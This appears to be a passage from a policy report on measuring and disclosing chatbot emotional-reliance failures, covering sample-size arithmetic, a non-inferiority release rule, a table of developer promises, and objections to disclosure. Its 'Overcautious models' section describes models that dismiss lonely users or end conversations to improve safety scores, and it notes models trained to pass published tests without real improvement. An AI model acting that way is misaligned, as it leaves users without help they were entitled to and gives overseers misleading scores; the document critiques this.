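| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Full text, with ten invented replies that pass and ten that fail |
| Cases | 1,600 simulated conversations of 40 replies each; clinicians wrote the scenarios without seeing any model's failures |
| Conversations with a failure | 30, or 1.9% (95% interval: 1.3% to 2.7%); previous model: 24, or 1.5% |
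| Grader | Clinicians confirmed 26 of the 30 failures and found 1 bad conversation among 300 random passes |
| Isolated or bereaved users | 14 failures in 400 conversations |
| Long conversations | First failure came in replies 1 to 20 in 8 conversations, and in replies 21 to 40 in 22 |
| Reference test | 97.1% of 1,000 unchanged cases passed; previous four models: 95.8% to 97.6% |
| Prevalence | 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment under the previous model, after correction for detector errors; new figure due 30 days after launch |
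| User outcomes | Registered survey of 20,000 consenting users about contact with friends; results due six months after launch |

A reader could work out from these few lines that the model fails isolated or bereaved users nearly three times as often as others (3.5% against 1.3%) and that most failures start late in a conversation. A reader could also check the headline figure. One bad conversation in a sample of 300 passes suggests about five among all 1,570, which roughly offsets the four false alarms. But because the sample is small, the grader could have missed several times more than five.

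### How many conversations it takes to detect a doubling

Suppose that an old model gives a bad response in 1 of every 10,000 real conversations and a new model does so in 2. The number of conversations needed with each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.0002. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is about 235,000 conversations per model.

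With that many, the developer would expect about 23.5 bad responses from the old model and 47 from the new one. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between the two counts by about 8.4. The expected gap of 23.5 is 2.8 times that, which matches the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula.

A small trial before launch would almost certainly miss the change. With 10,000 conversations per model, the developer would expect one bad response from the old model and two from the new one. Even the audit of Ash was too small to distinguish a rate of one per 10,000 from a rate of two. Stamatis and colleagues found three failures in 20,000 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.3 to 4.4 per 10,000. All three occurred in the September batch and none in the December batch, but if each failure were equally likely to occur in either batch, all three would occur in the same one a quarter of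 the time. The researchers had also made it harder for a December conversation to reach the psychologists.

A large service can collect enough conversations quickly. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had just one conversation a week, the service would collect 235,000 conversations in less than three minutes. At that scale, the doubling would also mean 90,000 more bad responses every week.

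Grading the conversations accurately is harder. If an automated grader wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 258 conversations with the old model and 282 with the new one. The false alarms reduce the chance of detecting the doubling from 80% to about 17%. To compensate, the developer could grade about 1.8 million conversations per model or have clinicians read the 540 flagged ones. If two clinicians each spent 15 minutes on every flagged conversation, the review would take 270 hours of work, or less than a week for a team of ten.

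The calculation assumes that conversations are independent. If a few attached users account for many of the bad responses, the developer should collect more data or count affected users instead. It should also randomly assign users to the two models.

### A dated follow-up report

A large developer could reasonably promise a report 30 days after launch, since the data arrive within minutes and clinicians could review them within a week. The report would give the rate of bad responses for the old and new models, with margins of error, and show whether pre-release tests had predicted the change. A second report after six months would cover user outcomes.

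The dated change log in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is already a suitable place for such updates. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI used the log to record that it had expanded its discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests.

Drug regulation offers a model for continued monitoring. After a drug goes on sale, its maker must keep collecting reports of side effects and pass serious ones to regulators. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) proposes a similar system for chatbots. Companies would share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. These reports would include borderline cases, which could reveal early warning signs. Companies would also publish their safety studies whatever the results.

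The drug industry also shows what can go wrong when a company controls the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues cite Vioxx, whose maker, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years before the drug left the market, exposing many patients to heart risks.

Side-effect reports would work less well for emotional reliance than for drugs. A patient may notice a rash and tell a doctor, but Marta, the invented translator, thinks of the chatbot as a comfort and has no reason to complain. A drug maker often doesn't know exactly how many people take its product, but a chatbot developer can count its users and check a random sample of conversations without waiting for complaints.

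### A release rule with a stated margin

When OpenAI described the May 2026 regression as statistically insignificant, it was asking whether the data proved that the new model was worse. By that standard, a developer with a very small test will rarely find a reason to delay a launch. Medical researchers can reverse the burden of proof with a non-inferiority trial, in which they must show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance.

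A developer could set the margin at two percentage points in the share of simulated conversations that contain a failure. It would then calculate a 95% interval for how much worse the new model might be, and act as follows.

| 95% interval for the increase in failures | Action |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 2 points | Release |
| Includes 2 points | Run a larger test, or release to 1% of users until live results are in |
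| Entirely above 2 points | Delay the release, or keep the old model for conversations that show signs of attachment |

For the invented model above, the interval runs from a 0.5-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase, so the developer could release it. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 Instant fell by 3.2 points. If the test was as small as the claim of no significance implies, the interval would probably include two points, and OpenAI would have had to run a larger test or slow the rollout.

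Such a test need not be large. If both models fail in 1% of conversations, a developer needs about 390 independent conversations per model for an 80% chance of meeting the two-point margin. A one-point margin would require about 1,550 per model.

The size of the margin is a value judgement. A two-point increase on hard cases could be a much smaller increase in ordinary use, so the developer should set a separate limit for live results. For example, it could commit to returning to the old model if the rate of bad responses doubles. It should also set the dates of its checks in advance, because checking every day until a result looks significant would produce many false alarms.

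If the rule relies on sending some conversations to another model, the developer should name that model and publish its score. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it planned to send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking may be better in a crisis, but it scored considerably worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5 Instant.

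### What developers have promised so far

Keeping a public record of such commitments has a precedent in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compared OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its actions. The table below does the same for promises about emotional reliance and closely related issues.

| Developer and date | Promise | Deadline | Evidence of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2024 | "to further study the potential for emotional reliance" | None | Two studies with MIT in March 2025 |
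| OpenAI, May 2025 | To block launches over "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good | None | No blocked launch found |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | To use future studies to understand extreme emotional use | None | Partial: a January 2026 study counted severe signs of attachment |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | "We expect to share more about this work soon" | "Soon" | First scores 81 days later |
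| OpenAI, September 2025 | To route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model | "Soon" | OpenAI reported rerouting in October 2025 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | To add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests | Future model releases | Scores from GPT-5.1 onwards, but no test for its always-on agents |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "further investigating" how GPT-5.1 handled emotional reliance | None | Later scores, but no findings from the investigation |
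| OpenAI, May 2026 (also March and August) | To "investigate the disparities" between offline and live results | None | No findings found |

None of these promises had a calendar date. OpenAI largely kept its promises to publish research and add tests, but it has not visibly kept the two that required it to explain an unfavourable or puzzling result. Outsiders can't check the promise about blocking launches, because a company has no reason to announce a model it decided not to release. OpenAI could let them check it by reporting each year how many launches it delayed over a model's behaviour, without naming the models.

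### Objections to fuller disclosure

A developer or its competitors could train a model to pass a published test without improving how the model treats users. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can learn a lot from even one sample question while the rest of the test stays private. An outside body could also hold a hidden set of conversations similar to the public ones. If a model passed 99% of the public cases but only 93% of the hidden ones, training on the public test would be a likely explanation.

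**Privacy.** Conversations about loneliness can identify someone even without a name, because they describe families, jobs and arguments. Stamatis and colleagues used only de-identified transcripts from people who had agreed to the research, and a university ethics board approved the study. Requiring consent can skew the sample, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone embarrassed about an attachment might be especially likely to refuse. Developers can publish totals without releasing any conversations, but they should leave out groups so small that a reader could recognise a member.

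A company that reports a regression gives its opponents in court useful evidence. OpenAI already faces dozens of lawsuits, and its lawyers might reasonably prefer a vague system card. Keeping results private offers limited protection, since courts can order a company to hand over internal records. A company can avoid creating those records by not running the test, but that would leave everyone worse off.

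A fixed schedule would help because a developer required to publish the same measurements for every model couldn't skip them when it expected bad results. Lawmakers could also bar plaintiffs from treating publication itself as an admission of fault, while still letting them use the underlying facts. Broader immunity would be harder to defend because it could stop injured users from proving that a company knew about a danger and did nothing.

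**Burden on small developers.** A companion app with 5,000 conversations a week would need 47 weeks to collect 235,000 conversations. Small companies could instead run a shared public test. One such test, VERA-MH, is free, and Belli and colleagues recommend running it with 100 simulated people and two conversations each, which most companies can afford. A similar test for emotional reliance would save each company from building its own. Writing up the results should take little time, because McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria.

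Regulators could reserve the 30-day live report for services with millions of users, but products designed for companionship should face stricter requirements at a smaller size. A romantic companion app with 100,000 devoted users may foster more emotional reliance than a coding assistant with ten million.

**Overcautious models.** The most serious objection is that a developer can improve its safety score by making a model cold. In one of the three failures in the audit of Ash, the chatbot helped a user who felt an urge to self-harm but did not provide a crisis line. The user later wrote that the urge had gone away after the conversation. That message doesn't prove that the reply was safe, but a model trained only to avoid such failures might have given a phone number and ended the conversation.

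The solution is to measure both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled unsafe requests better than before while refusing fewer harmless ones. A test of emotional reliance could include lonely users who would benefit from a conversation, and clinicians could count replies that dismiss them or send them away too soon. The release rule would then need a second margin, so that a model could not pass by giving more of these replies.

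### Publication, access and audit

Publishing results in a system card takes few resources and lets anyone compare models, but readers must trust that the developer counted correctly and didn't leave out a bad result. A fuller card would make errors easier to spot, but it wouldn't reveal figures the developer had decided to withhold.

A regulator can demand those figures, including ones too sensitive to publish, and companies may be more candid in a confidential report. But the public may learn nothing for years, as may happen with the Federal Trade Commission's orders to chatbot companies, and a regulator may lack the staff to analyse what it receives.

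Independent researchers can look for problems that neither the company nor the regulator thought to measure, but they often have to find their own data. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used conversations that people volunteered through channels that reached few of those affected. Such a sample can show how harmful conversations develop but not how common they are. Secure access to random samples of conversations would solve that problem, provided the company could not choose only friendly researchers or withdraw access after an unwelcome finding.

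An auditor can check whether the published figures match the company's records. For emotional reliance, the auditor would draw a new random sample of conversations, have clinicians grade it, and confirm that the developer had set its margin before testing. McCaslin and colleagues allow a lighter check for sensitive details, in which the developer shares them with an independent party and includes that party's statement in its report. But auditors usually depend on the company for payment and check only what their standard covers.

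These options work best together but could be introduced in stages. Developers could publish fuller cards now, without any new law or access to private conversations. An audit would then give outsiders reason to trust the numbers. But an auditor could confirm that 0.15% of users show signs of attachment without learning whether any of them had stopped seeing their friends. Researcher access would take longest to arrange because of the privacy risks, but it is the most promising way to learn about users' lives outside the chat.
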